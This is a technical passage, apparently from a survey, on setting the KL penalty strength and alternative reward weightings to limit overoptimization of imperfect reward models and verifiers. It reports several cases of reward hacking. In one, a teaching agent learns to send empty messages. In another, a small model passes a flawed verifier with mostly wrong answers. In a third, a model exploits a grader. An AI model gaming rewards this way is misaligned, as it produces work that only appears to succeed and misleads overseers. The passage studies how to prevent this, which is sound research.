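With β = 4, the group overrated by 10 makes up 0.001% of outputs after one round. It reaches 2% after four rounds, 21% after five and 77% after six. The sixth model is 0.7 nats from the fifth but 10 nats from the base model, so a team that monitored only the divergence within each round would see nothing alarming.

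Updating the reference gradually, as a running average of recent models, slows the accumulation without stopping it. When Zhu and colleagues let the reference follow the current model quickly, a generator rewarded for legible text learned faster but eventually produced plain text on flat backgrounds. Their remedy includes a second KL penalty towards a fixed version of the pretrained model. In the idealized case, with coefficients β₁ for the moving reference and β₂ for the fixed one, each round changes the tilt strength from t to

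(β₁·t + 1)/(β₁ + β₂)

This sequence converges to t = 1/β₂, so the fixed penalty alone determines the limiting strength of the accumulated tilt. The moving penalty affects only how quickly the tilt approaches that limit.

Real training can do better than this calculation suggests. In their work on gradient penalties, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter summarization model at β = 0.3, periodically resetting the reference model, and compared it with one trained at β = 0.06 without resets. After five resets, when the two optima should coincide, the proxy rewards were similar but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. Lowering β on a schedule while keeping the original reference model gave only part of this improvement.

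Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes, because long rounds settle in regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. But resets made no difference for one of the four summarization models, and on a set of general instructions they beat the ordinary penalty for only one of three model sizes. The formula for accumulated tilting describes where training would end if every round converged, but the gold reward also depends on the path.

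### What a KL limit allows

Developers who cannot estimate M often limit the KL divergence instead. But this restricts only how far the model moves, and a rare event can become common within a modest limit. If an event has base probability ε, the smallest divergence that raises its probability to q is

q·ln(q/ε) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

The next table solves this for the largest possible q.

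| KL limit (nats) | Event of one in a thousand | Event of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

A simple upper bound on q is (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε). The bound again depends on rarity only through its logarithm, so with KL limited to 1 nat, making an event a thousand times rarer reduces its maximum probability by little more than half. Whether the tilt's divergence comes from raising that event's probability depends on the scores.

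Limiting divergence from the base model may also fail to keep the outputs close to those of the people whose writing it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that an imitator must give some probability to behavior that its examples do not rule out, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. Optimization can then amplify that behavior while diverging only modestly from the base model. They prove that, for an idealized Bayesian imitator, the divergence needed to reach near-maximal reward in a novel situation stays small if the situation and the reward are simple to describe. Adding training data reduces this problem extremely slowly.

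The experiment used the language model Mixtral as both the base model and a simulated student. A trained agent played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to send empty messages, and the student usually sent empty replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the base model itself was likely to produce more.

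GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the agent's in 89% of transcript comparisons at a limit of 20 nats and 85% at 10 nats. A limit of 10 nats allows a model to always behave in a way that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly answered a student with silence.

In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The divergence per token was lower, so a low per-token figure does not rule out the problem. Conversation length also affects the choice of β. If starting a habit takes 10 nats once and the habit then adds 0.1 to the reward on every turn, M grows with the number of turns while ln(1/ε) stays at 10. The threshold β* is therefore 0.1 for a 10-turn conversation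 and 1 for a 100-turn conversation.

### Pass/fail rewards and the direction of change

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examine what a KL penalty can guarantee when an automatic verifier passes or fails each answer. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones. If training starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective never falls, which implies

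KL ≤ (1 − initial pass rate)/β

Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of accepted errors to √(KL/2). Suppose the base model passes 20% of the time. At β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.08 nats, so the probability of accepted errors can rise by at most 20 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence rises to 8 nats, and the bound on the change in probability exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

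Even the useful version of this bound does not determine the direction of the change. Moya and colleagues prove this with a verifier that accepts two kinds of answer, only one of which is correct. Swapping which kind is correct leaves the verifier's rewards, the base model and the KL penalty unchanged, so training makes the same updates in both cases. An update that makes errors rarer in one case therefore makes correct answers rarer in the other. So no choice of β based only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct answers.

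The result rules out a guarantee that covers both cases, but a penalty may still work well on a particular task. It is most useful when accepted errors were rare in the base model's outputs, because staying close to the base model then keeps them rare. In that case, the protection comes from the base model's existing tendency to answer correctly.

With pass/fail rewards, the exact tilt preserves the ratio of correct answers to errors among the answers that pass, but training may not. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues consider, there is one correct answer, one error that passes and one answer that fails. Training then increases the ratio of the more common passing answer to the less common one. In a neural network, the ratio of correct answers to passing errors can also shift when an update that favors correct answers over failing ones happens to favor passing errors even more.

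They demonstrated this with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model had matched the mixture at the start, an exact tilt to the same acceptance rate would have left about half of its answers correct.

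Labels from outside the verifier reversed the outcome. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to discourage errors, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Checking every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%. The task had an unusually obvious shortcut, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often verifiers fail in practice.

### A worst-case guarantee

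Knowing the typical size of the error allows a guarantee that does not depend on which outputs the reward model overrates. Bakshi and Bose prove that

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σe·√χ²

where σe is the standard deviation of the error under the base model and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The proof uses the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as the earlier bound on the average error. The bound is tight, because an error proportional to each output's extra weight reaches it.

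For a Gaussian score with standard deviation σr, the exponential tilt gives a proxy gain of σr²/β and a χ² of exp(σr²/β²) − 1. The table uses σr = 1 and σe = 0.5. Its last column gives the true gain if the error is independent Gaussian noise.

| β | Proxy gain | Largest possible loss to error | Guaranteed true gain | True gain with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
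| 1 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 0.04 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.66 | −1.7 | 1.5 |

The guarantee is best near β = 1 and worsens quickly below that, because the proxy gain grows in proportion to 1/β while √χ² grows exponentially. The last two columns show that the guarantee is also cautious, since at β = 0.5 the same size of error is compatible with either a true gain of 1.5 or a loss of 1.7.

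If σe is at least σr, no β guarantees a gain. The proxy gain is the covariance between the score and the reweighting factor, so by the same inequality it cannot exceed σr·√χ². The possible loss is at least as large as this bound. If σe is below σr, a weak enough tilt always guarantees a gain.

Bakshi and Bose also prove that the best weights for this guarantee are not exponential but those that maximize the proxy gain under a χ² penalty. These weights rise linearly with the score above a cutoff and are zero below it. With the strength set for σe = 0.5, they guarantee a true gain of 0.53 in the Gaussian example, compared with 0.34 for the exponential tilt and about −5 for picking the highest-scoring of 256 candidates.

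### The guarantee in practice

The robot experiments by Bakshi and Bose show how much damage a small β can do. Their planner used β = 3 for gentle search and β = 0.01 for hard search. The table gives the true return.

| Task and training labels | Copied policy, no search | Learned reward, β = 3 | Learned reward, β = 0.01 | True reward, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running), 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
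| Hopper (one leg), 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, gentle search improved on the copied policy, hard search undid the improvement, and a planner with the true reward more than doubled the copied policy's return. With human labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search but never under hard search. Hopper is less clear, because hard search lowered the return even with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed falls that came later.

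A very large β did not fully restore the copied policy either, because the planner then executed the average of its noisy candidate plans, which earned 852 on the drawer instead of 898. A large β returns the planner to whatever distribution its candidates come from.

Switching to the χ² weights while keeping β at 0.01 hardly helped, and the robot with human labels never opened the drawer in 10 runs. The theorem requires the right β as well as the right weights. Using the true error spread at each of 2,042 states, the optimal rule never chose weights that gave a lower average return than the unweighted plans did. Hard exponential search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state.

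Bakshi and Bose then estimated the spread from 100 pairs of plans ranked by true return. The planner succeeded in every drawer and plate run and kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return. But on HalfCheetah its return was only 357, less than that of gentle search. It also lost some of the benefit of search on a window-opening task where the learned reward was safe to optimize. A real robot would have no access to the true return, so people would have to rank the plans.

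### What a larger β gives up

A β large enough to suppress rare bad outputs also suppresses rare good ones. If the best 1% of outputs correctly score 3 above the rest, the tilt gives them 17% of the probability at β = 1 but less than 3% at β = 3. When true value is Gaussian, doubling β halves the gain from a perfect reward model.

A larger β does the most harm when the base model is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that a strong penalty holds the trained policy near the reference policy's level, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward's mistakes. There may be no good value in between. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty in their teaching experiment but could not find one that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and any penalty strong enough to prevent this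 kept the agent from learning at all.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model trained against a grader it could exploit. Without regularization, the model exploited the grader in up to 49.8% of its responses. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models on the same grade-school mathematics problems with two rewards. One came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, and the other came from a small language model acting as judge. Both also included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

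| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model ended up with almost no correct answers unless the penalty was applied. β was not tuned for these runs, so another value might have done less harm with the rule or helped more with the judge.

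## Choosing β from data and replacing the exponential weight

Developers who can measure true value on a sample of outputs can use those measurements to set β. They can also replace the exponential with a weight that grows more slowly as the score rises.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the selection strength at which average true value stops rising. It needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores might come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every output. The algorithm then takes three steps:

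1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile rank u, between 0 and 1.
2. Write the average true value as a function of the selection parameter (n for best-of-n) and differentiate it.
3. Solve numerically for the parameter at which the estimated derivative is zero.

Best-of-n gives an output of rank u the weight n·u^(n−1), so the best n satisfies

∫ v(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

For soft best-of-n, the covariance between true value and rank within a pool, averaged over pools, must be zero. This is the earlier condition Cov_t(v, r) = 0, applied to a finite pool with ranks in place of scores.

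In the paper's toy example, true value is proportional to u^12·(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the peak is 1, the average true value is 0.19 without selection, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.27 at n = 100. HedgeTune finds the n that maximizes this average.

The algorithm works with ranks, so any temperature it returns for soft best-of-n applies to ranks, not raw scores. Using the same number as β on raw scores would give a different distribution.

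The 10% gain over plain best-of-n reported earlier came from 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, with errors that the researchers deliberately added. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one. When true value under best-of-n rose and then fell as the pool grew, tuned soft selection reached about the same peak and stayed near it. When true value fell from the start, the best setting was no selection.

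The calibration sample must also contain the reward model's largest errors. In the earlier example with one bad output in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 base-model outputs would probably contain no bad outputs. The reward model would then look perfect, the estimated derivative would never reach zero, and the procedure would return the strongest selection available.

### More than one turning point

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true value, for any bounded true reward, is either monotonic or has exactly one turning point. An earlier example contradicted this for best-of-n, and the exact tilt has counterexamples too. Suppose the base model's outputs fall into four groups:

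| Base probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| about 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 4 | −1 |
| one in a million | 10 | +1 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 20 | −1 |

As β decreases, average true value falls from about −0.01 to −0.44 at β = 0.8, rises to +0.56 at β = 0.56, and falls to almost −1 at β = 0.33. The covariance is zero at two values of β. One of them, about 0.82, is a local minimum of the average, and a root-finding algorithm could return it as the recommended setting.

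The gap is in the step of the proof that applies a theorem by Karlin. The derivative of average true value is the average of v·ψ, where ψ is the rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the parameter. For a fixed parameter, v·ψ changes sign once as the score rises. Karlin's theorem limits how often the average of a function can change sign as the parameter varies, but it applies only when the function itself does not depend on the parameter, and ψ does.

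The argument works if it starts from true value instead. Let g(r) be the average true value of outputs with score r, and let c be any constant. The function g − c does not depend on the parameter. If g changes direction at most once, say from rising to falling, then g − c can go from negative to positive and back to negative, but never from positive to negative and back. Karlin's theorem carries this restriction over to the average, so the average cannot have a dip in the middle and has at most one turning point. The missing condition is therefore that average true value, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once. (The family of distributions must also meet a stronger form of the paper's positivity condition, which the exponential tilt, best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson all do.)

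A developer cannot assume that this condition holds. In some runs with trained reward models, Khalaf and colleagues saw true value fall or stay flat at small and medium n, then rise at large n. Plotting the whole curve and choosing its highest point is safer than solving for a zero of the derivative, although the sample can still lack rare errors.

### A model with a best temperature

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a case in which the best β has a formula. The base model's answer to a question is a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge's score for an answer is minus the squared distance from the judge's preferred answer, and the true value is minus the squared distance from the correct answer. Soft best-of-n selects among k answers.

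With an unlimited pool, the selected answer is Gaussian as well, and its mean lies a fraction w of the way from m to the judge's preferred answer, where

w = 2s²/(2s² + β)

Its variance is s²·(1 − w). Suppose m is the correct answer and the judge's preferred answer is off by b. The average squared error is then w²b² + s²(1 − w), which is lowest at w = s²/(2b²). Solving for β gives

β = 4b² − 2s²

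if this is positive. If it is not, the smallest possible β is best. The table uses s = 1, so the average squared error without selection is 1.

| Judge's error b | Best β | Squared error at the best β | Squared error as β goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | as small as possible | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.97 | 9 |

A worse judge needs a much larger β, but even the best β then helps very little. With b = 3, the best β removes only 3% of the error that remains without selection.

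Halder and Pehlevan's own formula also covers finite pools, but it is an approximation for weak selection. For b = 2 and an unlimited pool, it gives a β of 20 instead of 14. They also find that a perfectly accurate judge is generally not the best one. If the base model is biased, a weak tilt corrects only part of the bias, and a judge biased in the opposite direction can correct the rest.

They tested the predictions on grade-school mathematics problems, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate the answers and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge them. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature, and a more detailed judging prompt lowered the best temperature. They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

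### No single β for the robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot study discussed earlier, used a simulator to predict the result of each of 75 candidate actions. It compared several values of β under three kinds of simulator error: noise added to the predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, and one that responded too strongly. The table compares always choosing the top-scored action with the soft setting the paper highlights for each error. β is in units of the typical spread of scores within a pool.

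| Simulator error | β | Safe completion, top-scored | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top-scored | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 0.5 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 0.063 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 0.125 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Noisy positions also spread the scores more widely. On the raw scores, the three settings are about 0.055, 0.0015 and 0.0029, so the largest is 36 times the smallest. A robot's operators would need to know which kind of error they had before choosing a setting. The gains are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, and if the runs were independent, the improvements of about 4 points in safe completion would be only 1.5 standard errors.

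Tuning a different part of the selection rule gave no consistent gain. The score combined predicted safety and predicted progress, and the researchers refitted the two weights to true scores. For the two arm errors, they fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it was too weak. With noisy positions, the fit set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

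No such tuning could fix some errors. With noisy positions, the researchers applied a rule that rejects every action with a predicted violation. The rule still chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted no violation for any of those actions, so its scores could not identify them.

### Capping the score

A different weight can treat large score differences differently from small ones, which changing β cannot do. The simplest change is to replace r with the smaller of r and a cap c. The weight of any output is then at most exp(c/β) times the weight of an output that scores 0, however large the error in its score. The cap also keeps the normalizing constant finite when errors are heavy-tailed.

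The next table shows the effect of caps when β = 0.5, using the example in which one output in 100,000 is bad. That output has a true value of −3 and a score of 8.

| Cap | Share of bad outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | −2.62 |
| 6 | 18% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 1.00 |

A perfect reward model would give an average true value of 2.0 at this β, so a cap of 4 removes nearly all of the damage. Lower caps lose more true value than they recover because they erase real differences among good outputs. If the rare outputs were excellent instead, with a true value of 3, the cap of 4 would lower the average from 2.9 to 1.98.

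A cap also makes lowering β much less dangerous. As β goes to zero, the tilt selects evenly among all outputs that score above the cap. With a cap of 3, bad outputs make up 0.7% of these, and the average true value is 3.24.

A cap protects only against errors that push scores above the range of good outputs. In the trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, agreeing with the user gave an answer an advantage of about 0.73, which was enough to make wrong answers common. A cap low enough to remove an advantage of that size would also remove most of the information in the scores.

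### Weights that grow linearly

A penalty on the chi-squared divergence produces weights that grow linearly with the score, the form behind the worst-case guarantee of Bakshi and Bose. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply these weights to language models. They maximize the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to each output's weight to zero gives

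weight = max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where the cutoff λ makes the average weight equal to 1. If scores lie between 0 and R, the weight is at most 1 + R/β, while an exponential weight can come close to exp(R/β). For R/β = 10, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The penalties measure different things, so the values of β in the next table are not comparable with those for the exponential tilt. The table again uses the example with one bad output in 100,000, without a cap.

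| β in the chi-squared penalty | Share of bad outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 1.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 2.60 |
| 0.001 | 5.3% | 2.97 |
| 0.0001 | 45% | 0.86 |

True value peaks at about 2.97, compared with 0.96 for the exponential tilt and 3.4 for best-of-n. Near the peak the cutoff is about 2.7, so a bad output that scores 8 gets only about five times the weight of an ordinary output that scores 3.7. True value still collapses if β is small enough, because the cutoff then exceeds the scores of nearly all ordinary outputs.

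Huang and colleagues sample from these weights with an algorithm they call inference-time pessimism. It draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff. It then draws N more and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw. N has to be somewhat larger than R/β, but increasing it further does not make the selection more aggressive.

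Their guarantee compares the result with any chosen target policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores under the base model, and let C be 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the base model. Up to a constant factor, the loss in true value relative to the target is at most

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β

The second term grows when β is too large for the policy to reach the target, and the third grows when β is small enough for the policy to exploit errors. At β = ε/√C all three terms equal √C·ε. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because for any algorithm there is a problem on which the loss is at least a quarter of √C·ε.

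Best-of-n has a worse guarantee than the linear weights, even with the best n. Its bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is the cube root of R·C·ε². With R = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.22, compared with 0.1 for the linear weights. Exponential weights can fail to achieve the linear weights' bound whatever β is chosen, according to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite.

Choosing β this way requires estimates of both C and ε, and the bound is not very informative if the target is very rare. If the target always produces one output whose base probability is one in a billion, C is a billion, and √C·ε exceeds 1 unless ε is below about 0.00003. The guarantee also allows true value to decline as N grows, as long as it stays above the guaranteed level. In an experiment on mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew under best-of-n, but did not fall under inference-time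 pessimism.

### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, chooses between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its weight is

(1 + (α − 1)·r/β)^(1/(α − 1))

which approaches exp(r/β) as α approaches 1 and is linear at α = 2. At β = 0.1, an output that scores 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0 if α is close to 1, but 36 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 2.

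To set α, the method estimates how densely the top √N scores cluster near the maximum. It uses a larger α when they are denser, which makes selection less aggressive when many high scores may be inaccurate. In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates, its peak performance was higher than that of linear weights, and it avoided the declines seen with best-of-n.

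The linear weights in this comparison were weaker than those of Huang and colleagues because the formula has no cutoff. At α = 2, an output that scores 1 can be at most twice as likely, relative to its base probability, as one that scores 0.5, whatever the value of β. This could partly explain why linear weighting stopped improving early.

The method is also poorly suited to rare errors because it uses the distribution of scores, which does not show whether the high scores are deserved. In the main experiments, Hsu and colleagues set the method's reference level to the median estimate across prompts, which puts about half of the prompts above α = 1.5 regardless of the reward model's quality. They acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be misleading when scores form several clusters, and that the rule for converting it into α is a heuristic.

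### Penalizing uncertain scores

Another approach lowers each score according to its uncertainty before applying the exponential weight. Gaussian errors with standard deviation s give a class of outputs an effective bonus of s²/(2β), so subtracting that amount from each score cancels the bonus. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 for familiar replies with s = 0.5 and 4 for unfamiliar replies with s = 2. These penalties remove the factor of about 1,800 by which the tilt would otherwise favor the unfamiliar replies.

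The correction depends on an accurate estimate of s. If a developer believed that the spread for unfamiliar replies was 1 instead of 2, the penalty would be 1 instead of 4, and the class would still get about 400 times the weight it should. Even with the correct penalty, an excellent unfamiliar reply must score 3.75 higher than a familiar one to get the same weight. The penalty is also the same for every reply in the class, so overrated replies keep their advantage over the others.

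In practice, researchers often estimate uncertainty from disagreement between reward models. GARDO (He et al.), a training method for image generators, uses this disagreement to decide where to apply the KL penalty rather than to lower the score. It ranks the images in each batch by the proxy reward and by two auxiliary reward models, then penalizes the images whose proxy rank most exceeds their average auxiliary rank, about 10% of the batch. It also resets the reference model periodically and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others.

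The next table shows results for a reward that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. HPSv3 is a human preference model that was not used in training.

| Training | Reward being optimized | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Penalty on all images, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 |
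| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the optimized reward of unpenalized training and avoided most of the loss in quality, but it still ended below the untrained model on HPSv3. The ordinary penalty gave better images but a lower reward. GARDO did better on a second task, which rewarded legible text. After 600 steps it scored 0.92 for legibility and 9.75 on HPSv3, compared with 0.93 and 8.11 without a penalty. After 1,400 steps, its legibility score rose to 0.96 and its HPSv3 score fell to 9.51.

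Ranks show that the reward models disagree, but not how large the error is. An image that all three models overrate may receive no penalty, whatever its score. The paper also uses the two auxiliary models to measure quality, so HPSv3 is a more independent check than either of them.

He and colleagues found a simpler source of trouble in their training algorithm, which divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. When all images for a prompt have nearly the same reward, the division magnifies tiny differences, much as a very small β would. In training without a penalty, removing the division raised the HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91, so it solved only a small part of the problem.

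### Fitting the reward where the tilt will use it

The remaining option is to keep the exponential and train the reward model to be accurate on the outputs that the exponential weights most heavily. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* analyses this in a simplified setting with Gaussian inputs, where the true reward depends on a single direction and has an upper limit. A small network first learns that direction and then fits the reward by weighted least squares. The weights are either exp(label/β), where the label is the measured true reward, or exp(r₀/β), where r₀ is an earlier reward model.

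In the first stage, β must be above a fixed threshold so that a few misleading high-reward examples do not dominate before the network has learned the right direction. Earlier analyses that clipped the exponential weight required β to grow with the number of input dimensions, which would make the weights almost equal. Once the network has learned the direction, β can be lower.

The paper then bounds the difference in true value between a target policy and the tilt by the fitted reward. Part of the bound comes from using a different β from the target's. Another part comes from errors in the fit, and it grows as β falls. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak and the weights come from labels, the sampling error contributes a term proportional to

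β^(−1.375) · (number of examples)^(−1/4)

Halving β multiplies this term by 2.6, which would take about 45 times as much data to offset. If the weights come from an earlier reward model, the exponent of β depends on how many independent directions the network uses. For ten directions it is −3.5, and halving β would require about 16,000 times as much data. These are upper bounds, so the amount of data actually needed may be lower, but they also leave out a coverage factor that can grow as β falls.

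To choose β using this bound, a developer sets a tolerance for the fitting error, finds every β that keeps the bound within it, and picks the one that brings the tilt closest to the target policy. A less accurate earlier reward model can shrink the range of acceptable β values. The results are theoretical, and applying the rule to a language model would require constants that nobody has measured.

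The two kinds of weight also differ in which errors they correct. In the example with one bad output in 100,000, a bad output has a true value of −3, so at β = 0.5 label-based weighting gives it 0.0025 times the weight of an output with a true value of 0. The fit could overrate it badly with almost no increase in the weighted loss. This makes the coverage factor in the paper's bound very large, because the tilted model produces outputs that the weighted data hardly represent. Weights from an earlier reward model that scores the bad output at 8 would multiply its importance by about 9 million, and the fit would correct the error if the data contained such an output. Weighting can't replace missing labels, so the training data also need outputs drawn from a distribution that favors high scores, like the one Dandapanthula and colleagues used.
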